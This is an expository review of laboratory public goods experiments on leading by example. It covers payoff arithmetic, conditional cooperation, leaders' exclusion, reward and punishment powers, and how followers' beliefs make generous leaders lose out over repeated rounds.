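# Leading by example and sequential contribution in public goods experiments

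## The public goods game and what changes when one player moves first

A public good, such as street lighting or clean air, benefits every member of a group, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, but if everyone does so, nobody pays. Economists study this problem in the laboratory with the public goods game, in which each player keeps money or puts it into a common pot that pays every member. According to Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, Marwell and Ames ran the first experiments with the linear version in 1981. In this version, every token in the pot pays the same amount.

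In the simultaneous game, players choose their contributions without seeing anyone else's. In experiments on leading by example, one player, the leader, contributes first, and the others, the followers, see that contribution before deciding what to give. In the basic version, the leader cannot give orders or punish anyone and can influence the followers only by moving first. Economists want to know whether followers give more after a generous first contribution than they would have given without one, and whether the leader gains or loses by going first.

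The question also arises outside the laboratory. Gächter and Renner (2014) observe in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* that fundraisers publicize gifts from politicians and celebrities, apparently because they expect this to make others give more. They also cite a Swedish finding that the most common argument among people who excuse tax evasion is that those in leading positions break the rules too. Anthropic, an AI developer, hopes to raise its competitors' safety standards in a similar way, by adopting stricter ones first.

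### One round of the game

At the start of a round each player receives an endowment, which is the stock of tokens to keep or contribute. At the end of the round a player has earned

endowment − own contribution + MPCR × the group's total contributions.

MPCR stands for marginal per capita return, the amount each member receives from one token in the pot. Written in symbols, with *e* for the endowment, *g* for a contribution, *m* for the MPCR and *n* for the number of players, player *i* earns

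π*ᵢ* = *e* − *gᵢ* + *m*(*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₙ*).

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used groups of four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and Gächter and Renner used the same values with a leader. If all four players give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors earn only that 24, while the free rider also keeps the original 20 and earns 44.

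| Players giving all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Whichever row a contributor starts from, switching to free riding raises that player's earnings by 12 tokens and lowers the group's by 12. For each token contributed, the contributor gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 0.4 each. This conflict between the player and the group exists only if the MPCR is between 1/*n* and 1, which is why *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), a pooled analysis of leader experiments, includes only games in that range. Even a selfish player would contribute everything if the MPCR were above 1, and the group would lose by contributing if it were below 1/*n*, which is 0.25 with four players.

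The row with a single contributor shows the risk a leader takes. A leader who contributes everything earns 8 tokens if nobody follows, compared with 20 for contributing nothing.

### Why purely selfish players give nothing in either order

Suppose all the players care only about their own earnings, and all know this about one another. Economists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then the one before it.

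The followers see the leader's contribution before they decide, but it doesn't change their incentives. If the leader gives all 20 tokens, each follower earns 8 from them whatever that follower does next. Each token a follower gives still costs that follower 0.6 net, so the follower gives nothing, just as they would if the leader had given 11 tokens or none. The leader can anticipate this. Since no contribution will lead the followers to give, every token the leader gives is a loss of 0.6, and the leader gives nothing either.

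In theory, repeating the game does not raise contributions if the players know which round is the last. In the tenth round of ten, giving cannot influence later rounds, so everyone keeps everything. Giving in the ninth round therefore cannot change what happens in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, notes that zero contributions in every round is the only equilibrium of such a game. Having the players move one after another, instead of having a leader and a group of followers, does not help either. In the model in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023), full contribution breaks down once players know their places in the line, because those near the end have an incentive to free ride. If the players do not know their places and see only a single earlier decision, the same model has an equilibrium that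 can lead to full contribution.

The prediction that leaders will contribute nothing depends on what they believe about the followers. As Fischbacher and colleagues point out, a selfish player who expects a later player to give more when others give more may do best by contributing. So the prediction can fail even if leaders are selfish, provided that some followers are not, or that the leader thinks they are not.

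### Conditional cooperators and free riders

People in these experiments do contribute at first. Andreoni's players, in groups of five with 50 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5, contributed about half their tokens in the first round. By the tenth round, the average had fallen to roughly 6 or 12 tokens, depending on how he had formed the groups.

Fischbacher and colleagues studied who gives, and in response to what, using a variant of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each of 44 students in Zurich first chose an ordinary contribution without knowing the others' choices. They then filled in a 21-entry table, stating how much they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of their group. Afterwards, a four-sided die selected one member of each group whose table would count, while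 the ordinary contributions counted for the other three. For example, if those three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player's table listed 5 for that average, the fourth player gave 5 and the pot held 23. Any entry could affect how much real money players earned, so they had a reason to take every entry seriously. They played only once, so nobody could gain a reputation by filling in a generous table.

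In effect, three players move first and the fourth replies. A selfish fourth player should enter 21 zeros, and 13 of the 44 students did so. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, players who contribute more when others do. Four of these matched the others' average exactly. Most of the rest tended to give less, and 11.9 per cent of conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others had given. Six students had what Fischbacher and colleagues call hump-shaped schedules. They came close to matching the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three students fitted none of these patterns.

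The 13 free riders gave nothing in response to any average contribution by the others, but their ordinary contributions, made when they might have been moving before another player, averaged 2.0 tokens. Some of them may have given in the hope that others would respond, as the theory allows, but an average over 13 people is weak evidence for that.

Later studies have found the same broad types. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications totalling more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. Free riding was also frequent, but very few players gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, report that about 10 per cent of participants across samples show the hump-shaped pattern, with the turning point near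 half the endowment.

It is less certain how much of this giving reflects a wish to cooperate. All the Zurich students answered ten control questions correctly before they played, but people can understand the rules and still misjudge their own interests. Andreoni and Croson describe a later experiment by Andreoni that paid players by their rank within the session. Since players cannot all rise in rank together, those who understood the game had no cooperative reason to give, so any giving that remained looked like confusion. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least a third of cooperation in the ordinary game, and a taste for cooperation accounted for at least 43 per cent.

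Conditional cooperation may also explain why giving declines over the rounds. If most people give a little less than they have seen others give, and some give nothing, the average falls and conditional cooperators respond by giving even less in the next round. Fischbacher and colleagues expect this downward spiral even in groups where most people are conditional cooperators. A leader who gives a lot starts each round with a higher contribution for followers to respond to, but they still tend to give less than the leader, who therefore earns less than they do.

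### When leading pays

How much undershooting can a leader afford? Suppose the leader adds one token, and each of the *n* − 1 followers adds a share *r* of a token in response. The pot grows by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* tokens, of which the leader receives the fraction *m*. Leading pays if this return exceeds the token given up:

*m* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) > 1.

With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, the condition is 0.4 × (1 + 3*r*) > 1, so *r* must exceed 0.5. A leader breaks even when every follower adds half a token for each token the leader contributes, or when half of the followers match the leader in full and the others add nothing.

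For example, suppose the leader gives all 20 tokens, and the followers would have given nothing if the leader had given nothing.

- If each follower gives 10, the pot holds 50 and pays 20 a head. The leader earns 20, the same as with no contributions at all, and each follower earns 30.
- If each follower gives 16, the pot holds 68 and pays 27.2. The leader is now 7.2 tokens better off for having led, though each follower does better still, with 31.2.
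- If each follower gives 6, the pot holds 38 and pays 15.2, and the leader has lost 4.8 tokens by setting an example.

So when *r* is between 0.5 and 1 in this example, the leader profits from leading but still earns less than every follower.

The response *r* measures how much followers add because of the leader's contribution, per token the leader gives. It may be much less than the ratio of their giving to the leader's. Suppose followers give 12 tokens after the leader gives 20, but would have given 6 if the leader had given nothing. The ratio is 0.6, which seems to be above the threshold, but the leader's 20 tokens raised their giving by only 6, so *r* is 0.3 and the leader would have earned more by keeping the tokens.

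Eisenkopf and Kölpin arrive at the same threshold from a model in which each player gives either everything or nothing. When the followers who are willing to cooperate take their cue from the leader, the leader contributes if the expected share of free riders is below

(*mn* − 1) / (α + *m*(*n* − 1)),

where α stands for how much the leader minds earning less than others. With α at zero, four players and an MPCR of 0.4, this is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5 again. With α at 1, so that falling a token behind the followers' average hurts as much as losing a token, it drops to about 0.27, and the leader needs nearly three-quarters of the followers to reciprocate. How much the leader minds earning *more* than others does not enter into it. The choice turns on how many people the leader expects to bring along, and a leader who can put up with being exploited will give in groups where a prouder one will not.

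A larger group helps the leader if nothing else changes, because there are more people to respond. With ten players and the MPCR still at 0.4, *r* need only exceed about 0.17. In practice, as Eisenkopf and Kölpin warn, experimenters usually lower the MPCR when they enlarge the group, which pushes the threshold back up. Similarly, Cartwright and Patel (2010) show in *Imitation and the incentive to contribute early* that when players contribute one after another, those who think imitation likely enough will want to contribute if they are early enough in the order to have enough people left to influence.

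The Zurich tables allow a rough estimate of how real followers would respond to a leader. Half of the students were conditional cooperators. If they had all matched exactly and everybody else had given nothing, *r* would have been 0.5 and a leader would have broken even. Most of the conditional cooperators gave less than an exact match. The students with hump-shaped schedules make up some of the shortfall while contributions stay below 10 tokens, but add to it above that level. A leader would therefore come out near even on a modest contribution and would probably lose on each token after the tenth. The estimate is crude because the students were responding to the average of three people, not to one leader, but it suggests that the margin between gain and loss is narrow.

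### Why followers follow

On average, followers responded to the leader enough that groups with a leader gave more than groups without one in the 14 studies that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled. One explanation is reciprocity, with followers repaying a generous leader and holding back from a stingy one. Another is that the leader knows more about the project's value, so followers can take a large contribution as a sign that the project is worth supporting. This cannot explain much in the basic game, where all the players have read the same payoff formula. Gächter and Renner set out to test a third explanation, that a follower who sees the leader give may expect the *other followers* to give more, and may then match that expectation.

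### Fixed groups, rematched groups and leaders chosen by lot

Experimenters often repeat the game, which gives players motives that have little to do with example. In a fixed group, a selfish follower might match the leader in round three only to keep the leader giving in round four. To remove this motive, many experimenters shuffle players into new groups after every round. Andreoni introduced this procedure to public goods experiments and called players in fixed groups Partners and rematched players Strangers.

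Partners gave less than Strangers, an average of 16.6 tokens out of 50 compared with 20.7, though they should have given more if strategy were what kept contributions up. In the tenth round, 70 per cent of Partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5 per cent of Strangers. Andreoni then surprised some players by announcing another set of rounds. Partners went back to roughly what they had given at the start, while Strangers' contributions recovered only briefly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving declines because players gradually learn that free riding pays, since players who had learned that would have had no reason to start giving again.

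Later comparisons did not settle whether people give more when they are rematched each round (Strangers) or stay in the same group (Partners). Andreoni and Croson count four results in which Strangers gave more, five in which Partners did and four with no difference. They prefer the explanation of Palfrey and Prisbrey, who concluded that rematching makes people's behaviour more erratic without changing their preferences. Andreoni and Croson still recommend rematching for anyone testing a prediction about a single round. Studying how leaders shape beliefs over time requires fixed groups, so Gächter and Renner kept theirs together for ten rounds. They analysed the tenth round separately because followers then have no strategic reason to match the leader.

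The leader must also be chosen carefully, because people who volunteer to go first may well be more generous than others, or more confident that others will follow. A group led by a volunteer might therefore have given more in any order of play. Drawing the leader by lot removes that difference. Gächter and Renner also kept their leaders anonymous, so that status, charisma, ability and persuasiveness could play no part. They acknowledge that this is a very minimal form of leadership, because these attributes often matter a great deal outside the laboratory. They also left the word "leader" out of the instructions, which referred only to the participant who decides first.

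## Leaders who can exclude or punish followers

If a follower gives nothing, a leader who can only go first can respond only by giving less in the next round. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, gave some leaders exclusion power, the right to shut a member out of the group and its returns for a time. Players were in fixed groups of four, with 25 tokens each per round and an MPCR of 0.4.

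The main part of the experiment lasted 16 rounds and had five conditions. One was the simultaneous game, with no leader. In two others, a leader contributed first but had no further power; the role was fixed in one and rotated among the members in the other. The last two conditions also had fixed and rotating leaders, but after seeing what each follower had given, the leader could exclude at most one of them from the next round. If the leader did so, the group played that round with three members, and the excluded member returned in the round after.

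Groups without a leader contributed 40 per cent of their tokens on average, and groups whose leader had no power contributed 52 per cent. Groups whose leader could exclude followers contributed 83 per cent, or 20.78 tokens out of 25. The token figure comes from Rivas and Sutter (2008), *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, which reuses the data on 14 groups with no leader and 14 with a fixed leader who could exclude. Contributions declined over the rounds in the groups without a leader, as they usually do, but stayed level in the groups where the leader could exclude. Güth and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders, so the power to exclude seems to have worked whether or not the same person always held it.

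### What a follower loses by exclusion

Under the instructions that Rivas and Sutter reprint, an excluded member keeps her endowment for the round and gets nothing from the pot. If all four members of a group contribute their 25 tokens, the pot holds 100 and pays each of them 40. A follower who keeps her tokens for one round reduces the pot to 75, which pays 30, so she earns 55 and gains 15 by free riding. If the leader excludes her from the next round, she earns 25 instead of a possible 40 and loses 15. Her total over the two rounds is then 80 tokens, the same as if she had cooperated in both.

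The two amounts are equal at lower contributions too. If everyone gives *g* tokens, free riding gains a follower (1 − *m*)*g* and exclusion costs her (*nm* − 1)*g*. These are equal when *m* = 2/(*n* + 1), which for four players is 0.4, the value in this experiment. With an MPCR of 0.5 the loss would be twice the gain, and with 0.3 it would be less than a third of it. In the Jena sessions, the threat of exclusion was therefore just large enough to cancel the profit from free riding, and only if the leader was certain to carry it out.

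A purely selfish follower with any doubt about that should still have kept her tokens. But many followers are conditional cooperators, and a threat that removes most of the profit from free riding may be enough to make them contribute. The threat also gives them less reason to fear that others in the group will exploit them.

A leader loses little by carrying out the threat to exclude a follower. If the follower would have given nothing again, excluding her leaves the pot unchanged. If she would have given all 25 tokens, the leader loses 0.4 × 25 = 10 tokens. This makes the threat easier to believe than one that always reduces the leader's earnings. However, backward induction still predicts zero contributions in a group of selfish players because, as Rivas and Sutter note, a leader who expects nothing from a follower is indifferent between excluding her and keeping her.

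Limiting the leader to one exclusion per round weakens the threat of exclusion. Suppose two followers keep all their tokens while the leader and the third follower give everything. Each free rider still gains 15, but if the leader chooses between them at random, each expects to lose only half of what an excluded follower loses. So the threat is strongest against a single free rider in a generous group and weakest in a group where free riding is already common.

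Leaders seldom excluded anyone. The numbers of observations in Rivas and Sutter's regressions imply that 27 exclusions took effect in the 14 groups over the 16 rounds, about one for every eight of the leaders' 210 opportunities. Leaders were more likely to exclude members whose contributions fell further below their own. Excluded members contributed an estimated 2 tokens more after returning than they otherwise would have, though this effect was only weakly significant.

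Followers in these groups also nearly matched the leader, who gave an estimated 0.63 tokens more than they did. That difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so leaders no longer earned noticeably less for going first. At the average contributions, players earned about 31 tokens a round without a leader and about 36 under a leader who could exclude, even after allowing for the smaller pot in rounds with three members.

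### Voting on whether to keep the leader

Before rounds 17 and 21, group members voted on whether to have a leader for the next four rounds. Güth and colleagues report that only a minority of groups managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better than those without.

Groups with a fixed leader who could exclude followers were more willing to keep their leader. Of these 14 groups, 8 did so in the first vote and 9 in the second. Six groups kept their leader both times, five once and three never. The failed votes don't show that most people disliked having a leader, because all four members, including the leader, had to agree. If members voted independently, 87 per cent of them would have to be in favour for 57 per cent of groups to reach unanimity, the share in the first vote.

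Rivas and Sutter analysed these votes together with those in groups whose leaders could give rewards. A member's own past contributions did not significantly predict the vote, so there was no clear sign that free riders, who had the most to fear from exclusion, used the veto more than others. Members were more likely to vote for a leader if the rest of the group had given a lot. Groups that had done badly under a leader tended to remove the leader, and then did worse. Part of the later gap between groups with and without leaders must therefore have existed before the vote.

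### Members with unequal endowments

*Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity* (Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden, 2007) found that giving leaders the power to exclude did not significantly raise contributions in groups whose members had different endowments. Having a leader did raise average contributions in these groups, but by less than when endowments were equal, and it had almost no effect if the players did not know how the endowments were distributed.

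One possible reason is that rich members gain more from free riding and lose less from exclusion than poor members do. In a group where two members have 15 tokens and two have 35, with the same MPCR and the same rule for an excluded member's pay, the pot again pays 40 each if everyone gives everything. A poor member gains 9 tokens by free riding once and loses 25 if the leader then excludes her. A rich member gains 21 and loses only 5. The threat of exclusion would therefore deter mainly the members who have less to contribute.

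A separate problem is that followers who don't know a leader's endowment can't tell whether the leader's contribution is generous. Fifteen tokens is everything one of these leaders has and less than half of what another has.

### Leaders who can give rewards

Rivas and Sutter also tested leaders who could reward followers. In 19 groups, a leader chosen by lot could award one follower 10 tokens after each round. The leader and the other two followers each paid 2 tokens towards the award, so the group made a net gain of 4 tokens.

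Groups whose leader could reward followers contributed 14.16 tokens on average, or 57 per cent of the endowment. Groups without a leader contributed 10.04, but the difference was only weakly significant, and Rivas and Sutter found no significant gain over groups whose leader had no power. Groups in which a member could volunteer to go first, but could not give rewards, contributed 15.70. Contributions declined over the rounds, and leaders gave rewards less often over time.

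The reward was smaller than what a follower could gain by keeping all 25 tokens. Contributing them costs 15 net, while the difference between receiving the reward and paying for another follower's is 12. A follower could still gain by contributing 10 more tokens, at a net cost of 6, if that was enough to win the reward. But only one of the three followers could win in a round, whereas all of them faced the threat of exclusion. Members also seem to have valued these leaders less, since 5 of the 19 groups kept theirs in the first vote and 9 in the second.

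Followers who received a reward gave an estimated 4.42 tokens more in the following round, over twice the estimated effect of an exclusion. Exclusion power was still more effective overall, probably because it influenced the many followers whom the leader never had to exclude.

### Is it the power or the example?

The experiment by Güth and colleagues suggests that the leader's example raises contributions by 12 percentage points and that the power to exclude adds another 31. It cannot show how much of the 31 depends on the example, because only people who contributed first could exclude others. Other experiments suggest that the power to exclude can raise contributions without a leader's example. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) added ostracism to an ordinary public goods game with fixed groups. Contributions and net earnings both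 rose, although expulsions made the groups smaller.

Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018), in *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, aimed to separate the two effects. They assigned 288 participants in Aachen to 72 groups of four, which played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Half the groups had a leader chosen by lot, and in the other half all members contributed simultaneously. Within each half, a third of the groups had no sanctions, a third could reward and a third could punish.

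In groups with a leader, only the leader could reward or punish, and received 20 extra tokens each round to do so. In groups without a leader, each of the four members received 5 extra tokens. Each token spent raised or lowered another player's earnings by 3 tokens, and players kept any they did not spend. A follower gained 12 tokens by contributing nothing, so a leader could cancel that gain by spending 4 tokens on punishment.

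Without sanctions, groups with a leader contributed slightly less than groups without one (9.8 tokens compared with 11.3), but the difference was not significant. When all members could use sanctions, average contributions rose to 15.9 tokens with rewards and 16.9 with punishments. When only a leader could use them, the averages were 14.5 with rewards and 13.8 with punishments. Gürerk and colleagues conclude that sanctions raised contributions and that the leader's example did not raise them further.

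Each condition had only 12 groups, whose averages varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the example. The 12 points that Güth and colleagues found would be 2.4 tokens here, well within the random variation. Eisenkopf and Kölpin place the two experiments on opposite sides of a divided literature on leaders without power. The comparison between leaders and peers also changes both the order of moves and the number of people who can punish, so any harm from concentrating power in one person could cancel out a benefit from the example.

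Earlier experiments that Gürerk and colleagues review make the second possibility less likely. In these experiments, only one person could punish and everyone contributed at the same time. Several found that groups gave about as much as when all members could punish. Grieco and colleagues found an improvement when the power to punish went to whoever had contributed most in that round. A good record of giving may therefore matter when a group chooses who can punish, even if that person does not contribute first.

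Followers also followed the leader's example less closely when the leader could punish or reward them. The average correlation between a leader's contributions and the followers' was 0.75 with no sanctions, 0.50 with punishments and 0.21 with rewards. With rewards, followers gave more than the leader, 15.0 tokens compared with 13.1. Presumably they were trying to earn the leader's rewards, which went mostly to those who gave at least as much as the leader.

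One result does hint that leading by example can make a leader's punishment more effective. A follower raised her next contribution by an estimated 1.17 tokens for each token a leader spent on punishing her, but by only 0.35 for each token a peer spent. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that followers may accept punishment more readily from someone who has already taken the risk of contributing first. Alternatively, followers under a leader may have been giving less to begin with and so had more room to increase.

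### What the sanctions cost

Contributions alone overstate the benefit of punishment, because punishing reduces the earnings of both the person who pays for it and the person punished. *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang, Elvis and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence on this. Groups of four played 32 rounds, also with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, and the computer drew a new leader at random each round. In two of the conditions, the leader could reward or punish at the same rate of 3 tokens for 1. These leaders received no extra tokens and paid from their earnings in that round.

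The table shows averages per player per round in both experiments. The last column includes the rewards and punishments but not the extra tokens that the Aachen players received.

| Experiment and condition | Contribution | Earnings before sanctions | Earnings after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gürerk and colleagues: no leader | 11.3 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Leader only | 9.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| No leader, all can reward | 15.9 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
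| Leader can reward | 14.5 | 28.7 | 33.8 |
| No leader, all can punish | 16.9 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| Leader can punish | 13.8 | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues: no leader | 4.7 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Leader only | 7.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Leader can reward | 12.8 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| Leader can punish | 14.4 | 28.6 | 26.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report average earnings of 26.94 and 26.34 for the two conditions with sanctions, but those averages give the one leader as much weight as the three followers combined. The table weights every player equally, and the resulting averages agree with what the contributions and the tokens spent on sanctions imply.

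In the Aachen experiment, giving leaders the power to punish raised each player's earnings from the game by 2.4 tokens, but the punishments used up about 1.7 of those tokens. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the gain was about 4 tokens and the cost a little under 2. In both experiments, groups were better off with a leader who could punish than with one who could not, though only barely in Aachen.

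Average earnings in the last column are much higher with rewards, largely because the experimenters tripled each token spent on a reward. Few managers or governments can give bonuses worth three times what they cost. If a reward had only moved a token from one player to another, and everyone had behaved the same, average earnings would have been those in the column before sanctions. They would still have been higher with rewards than with punishment, at 28.7 versus 26.6 in Aachen and 27.7 versus 26.8 in the other experiment. But the difference would have been much smaller, and followers might have contributed less for a smaller reward.

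Leaders' own earnings depended heavily on which power they had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, leaders without power earned 20.3 tokens a round, less than the 22.8 that players earned in groups with no leader. Leaders who could reward earned only 21.0, while their followers earned 32.9. Leaders who could punish earned 25.5 and their followers 27.2. The power to punish made leading profitable, mainly by getting followers to contribute. Leaders spent less than half as much on punishments as on rewards, since they have to pay for a reward each time a follower behaves well, while a threat that works costs nothing.

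Leaders do not always see this at the start. In an earlier experiment that Gürerk and colleagues describe, 19 out of 20 leaders first chose the power to reward. Many switched to punishments after seeing contributions fall, and most had done so by the last phase.

### Leaders who misuse their power

Players sometimes punish someone who contributed more than they did, which experimenters call antisocial punishment. In Aachen it made up 3.3 per cent of the punishments by leaders and 13.3 per cent of those by peers. Some peers may have been taking revenge for an earlier punishment, a motive leaders did not have because followers could not punish them. Rivas and Sutter also found that a small number of low contributors sanctioned high ones.

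These low rates come from students who held a temporary role in an anonymous group. Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, studied actual leaders of groups that manage shared forests in Ethiopia. In the experiment, the leaders could punish group members as third parties but did not contribute themselves. They could not lead by example, so the experiment isolates how they used their power to punish.

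All the leaders faced the same situation, but some punished to promote equality and efficiency while others punished indiscriminately. Kosfeld and Rustagi found that groups whose leaders cared about equality and efficiency had better forest outcomes, while groups with antisocial leaders had relatively poor ones. The leaders were not randomly assigned to their groups, so a cooperative community may simply be more likely to end up with a fair leader. In the laboratory, Harrell and Simpson found that groups gave more when the person who could punish was prosocial than when that person was selfish. But even the groups with prosocial leaders gave no more than groups in which every member could punish.

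## Followers who give less than the leader, and leaders who then give up

Gächter and Renner ran an experiment in Erfurt in which 12 groups with a leader and 12 without one played ten rounds. The leaders had no power to exclude or punish. They gave 54 per cent of their tokens on average, while followers gave 46 per cent, and the leaders cut their contributions over time. Groups with a leader contributed 48 per cent on average, compared with 51 per cent for groups without one. That difference is well within chance, but it gives no sign that having a leader helped.

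Because of that gap, leaders earned less than members of groups without a leader, while followers earned about the same. At those averages, a leader earned 24.6 tokens a round from the game, a follower 26.2, and a member of a group without a leader 26.1. Gächter and Renner call this the leader's curse.

Leaders may have raised contributions in the first round. The lines that Gächter and Renner fitted through their group averages imply that members gave about 12.5 tokens each in that round in groups with a leader, compared with 11.4 in groups without one. Over the next nine rounds, the averages were 9.3 with a leader and 10.1 without. Neither gap is large for so few groups, but an early advantage that later disappears is consistent with the way followers formed their beliefs.

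### What followers expected of one another

Gächter and Renner measured followers' beliefs about one another in every round. After seeing the leader's contribution, each follower entered her own and, on the same screen, estimated the average contribution of the other two followers. An estimate within half a token of the truth earned 20 points, equal to a full round's endowment. Otherwise she received 10 points divided by her error in tokens, so a miss of 2 tokens earned 5 points. Leaders estimated what their three followers would give, and members of groups without a leader estimated the average of the other three.

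In the first round the leaders gave 5, 10, 12, 15 or 20 tokens. The more the leader gave, the more each follower expected from the other followers, and on average followers gave almost exactly what they expected. This is the cleanest evidence in the experiment, because the leaders had been picked by a draw and nobody had yet seen what the followers would give, so a leader could not have been adapting to the group. The same relationship held in the last round, where strategy cannot explain it.

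The leader seems to have changed what followers expected others to contribute without making them more willing to cooperate. People who expected the same amount from others contributed almost the same amount whether or not their group had a leader. But followers entered their contributions and estimates together, so some may have chosen a contribution first and then reported an estimate that justified it, although a wrong estimate cost them money.

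From the second round on, followers could also base their estimates on what the other followers had given before. In Gächter and Renner's regression, a follower's estimate rose by 0.37 tokens for each token the leader gave in the current round, by 0.52 for each token the other followers gave on average in the previous round, and by 0.09 for each token of her own previous estimate.

Suppose every follower in a group gave 6 tokens last time and had expected 6. If the leader gives 6 again, a follower expects 5.9 from the others. If the leader gives 20, the follower expects 11.1. The leader's 14 extra tokens therefore raise expectations by about 5.

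This weighting makes sense because a follower can predict the other two followers better from what they gave in the previous round than from the leader's latest contribution. In the first round she has no such record, so the leader's opening contribution matters much more. Gächter and Renner conclude that a leader who starts low can hardly correct the mistake later. They suggest this may be why corporate cultures are hard to change and tax evasion is hard to fight.

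### How partial matching wears the example down

Averaged over the ten rounds, leaders gave 10.9 tokens, followers expected 10.0 from one another, and followers gave 9.2. About half of the gap between leaders and followers arose because followers expected one another to give less than the leader, and the rest because they gave slightly less than they expected from one another. Leaders could therefore earn less than followers even if no follower was a determined free rider.

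Leaders gave about what they expected from their followers, or somewhat more, especially towards the end. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite a 2012 experiment by Teyssier with the same result. If so, most leaders are also conditional cooperators, willing to go first but not to keep giving much more than everyone else.

Contributions shrink when a leader tries to match followers who give slightly less than the leader. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled the experimental literature and found that followers contribute about 79 per cent of what the leader contributes. Suppose a leader gives 20 tokens in the first round and afterwards gives what each follower gave in the previous round, while the followers always give 79 per cent of the leader's contribution. The table compares this leader with one who gives 20 every round, again with four players and an MPCR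 of 0.4.

| Round | Matching leader gives | Followers give | Matching leader earns | Leader who holds at 20 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 20.8 | 27.0 |

The matching leader's contribution halves about every three rounds. Over ten rounds this leader earns 230 tokens, while one who keeps contributing the same amount earns 270, so on these assumptions cutting back to avoid being exploited leaves the leader 40 tokens worse off. Each follower loses 64 tokens, earning 248 under the matching leader instead of 312.

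Followers in Erfurt gave 85 per cent of what their leaders gave. If leaders had exactly matched their followers' contributions from the previous round, contributions in rounds two to ten would have averaged about half of the first-round level. They actually averaged about three-quarters, so leaders evidently tolerated some shortfall before they responded. In the studies that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, leaders did not cut back more than their followers did.

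When members contribute one after another, contributions can also fall within a single round. If each person gives 79 per cent of what the previous one gave, a line of four that starts at 20 tokens gives 20, 15.8, 12.5 and 9.9. The matching leader gives the same amounts over four rounds. Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger (2012) studied such lines in *Vanishing leadership and declining reciprocity in a sequential contribution experiment*, with a new random order in every round. In some sessions players could see what those before them had given, and in others they moved in turn without seeing this.

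Figuieres and colleagues found that taking turns had no effect by itself. Contributions rose only when players could see the earlier ones, and the influence of the early givers disappeared within the round. The number of players in the sequence had no significant effect on average contributions.

### Leaders who could not give up

Holding firm looks easy in the table because the table assumes that followers keep giving 79 per cent regardless of what they have seen other followers give. Gächter and Renner's estimates allow for followers' influence on one another. In their data, a follower's contribution rose by 0.64 tokens for each token she expected from the others and by 0.36 for each token she had given in the previous round. These figures can be combined with the estimates for beliefs to calculate how followers respond to a leader who gives one extra token in every round. Each follower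 gives an extra 0.24 tokens in the first round, then 0.43, 0.56, 0.67 and 0.74 in the next four, as followers react to one another's increases as well as to the leader's.

The break-even response in this game is 0.5, so a leader who persists would lose in the first two rounds, gain from the third on, and be ahead overall by the fifth. This is more optimistic than Gächter and Renner's conclusion, and probably too optimistic. Some people give more than others in every round, and in a regression of this kind such habits can look like a response to earlier rounds. The Erfurt experiment also did not require leaders to persist, so few of these groups may have experienced what the calculation describes.

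*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) comes closer to testing persistence. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without, and half the groups started with the leader rounds. The game was designed with pollution in mind and involved avoiding a shared harm. Each player divided 20 tokens between two projects. A token in the harmful project earned the investor 0.7 but cost every group member, including the investor, 0.1. A token in the harmless project earned the investor 0.4 and affected nobody else.

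Moving a token into the harmful project raised a player's earnings by 0.2 and lowered the other four players' combined earnings by 0.4. Each player earned 4 if everyone put all their tokens into it and 8 if nobody used it. The problem is the same as in the public goods game, except that players contribute by keeping tokens out of the harmful project.

The experimenters had secretly instructed the leaders to put no more than 6 tokens into the harmful project, as van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) explain in a companion study, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*. Because the leaders' behaviour could not depend on the followers', their high restraint is good evidence of how followers treat a leader who never gives up, though it is no evidence of what leaders do when they are free to choose.

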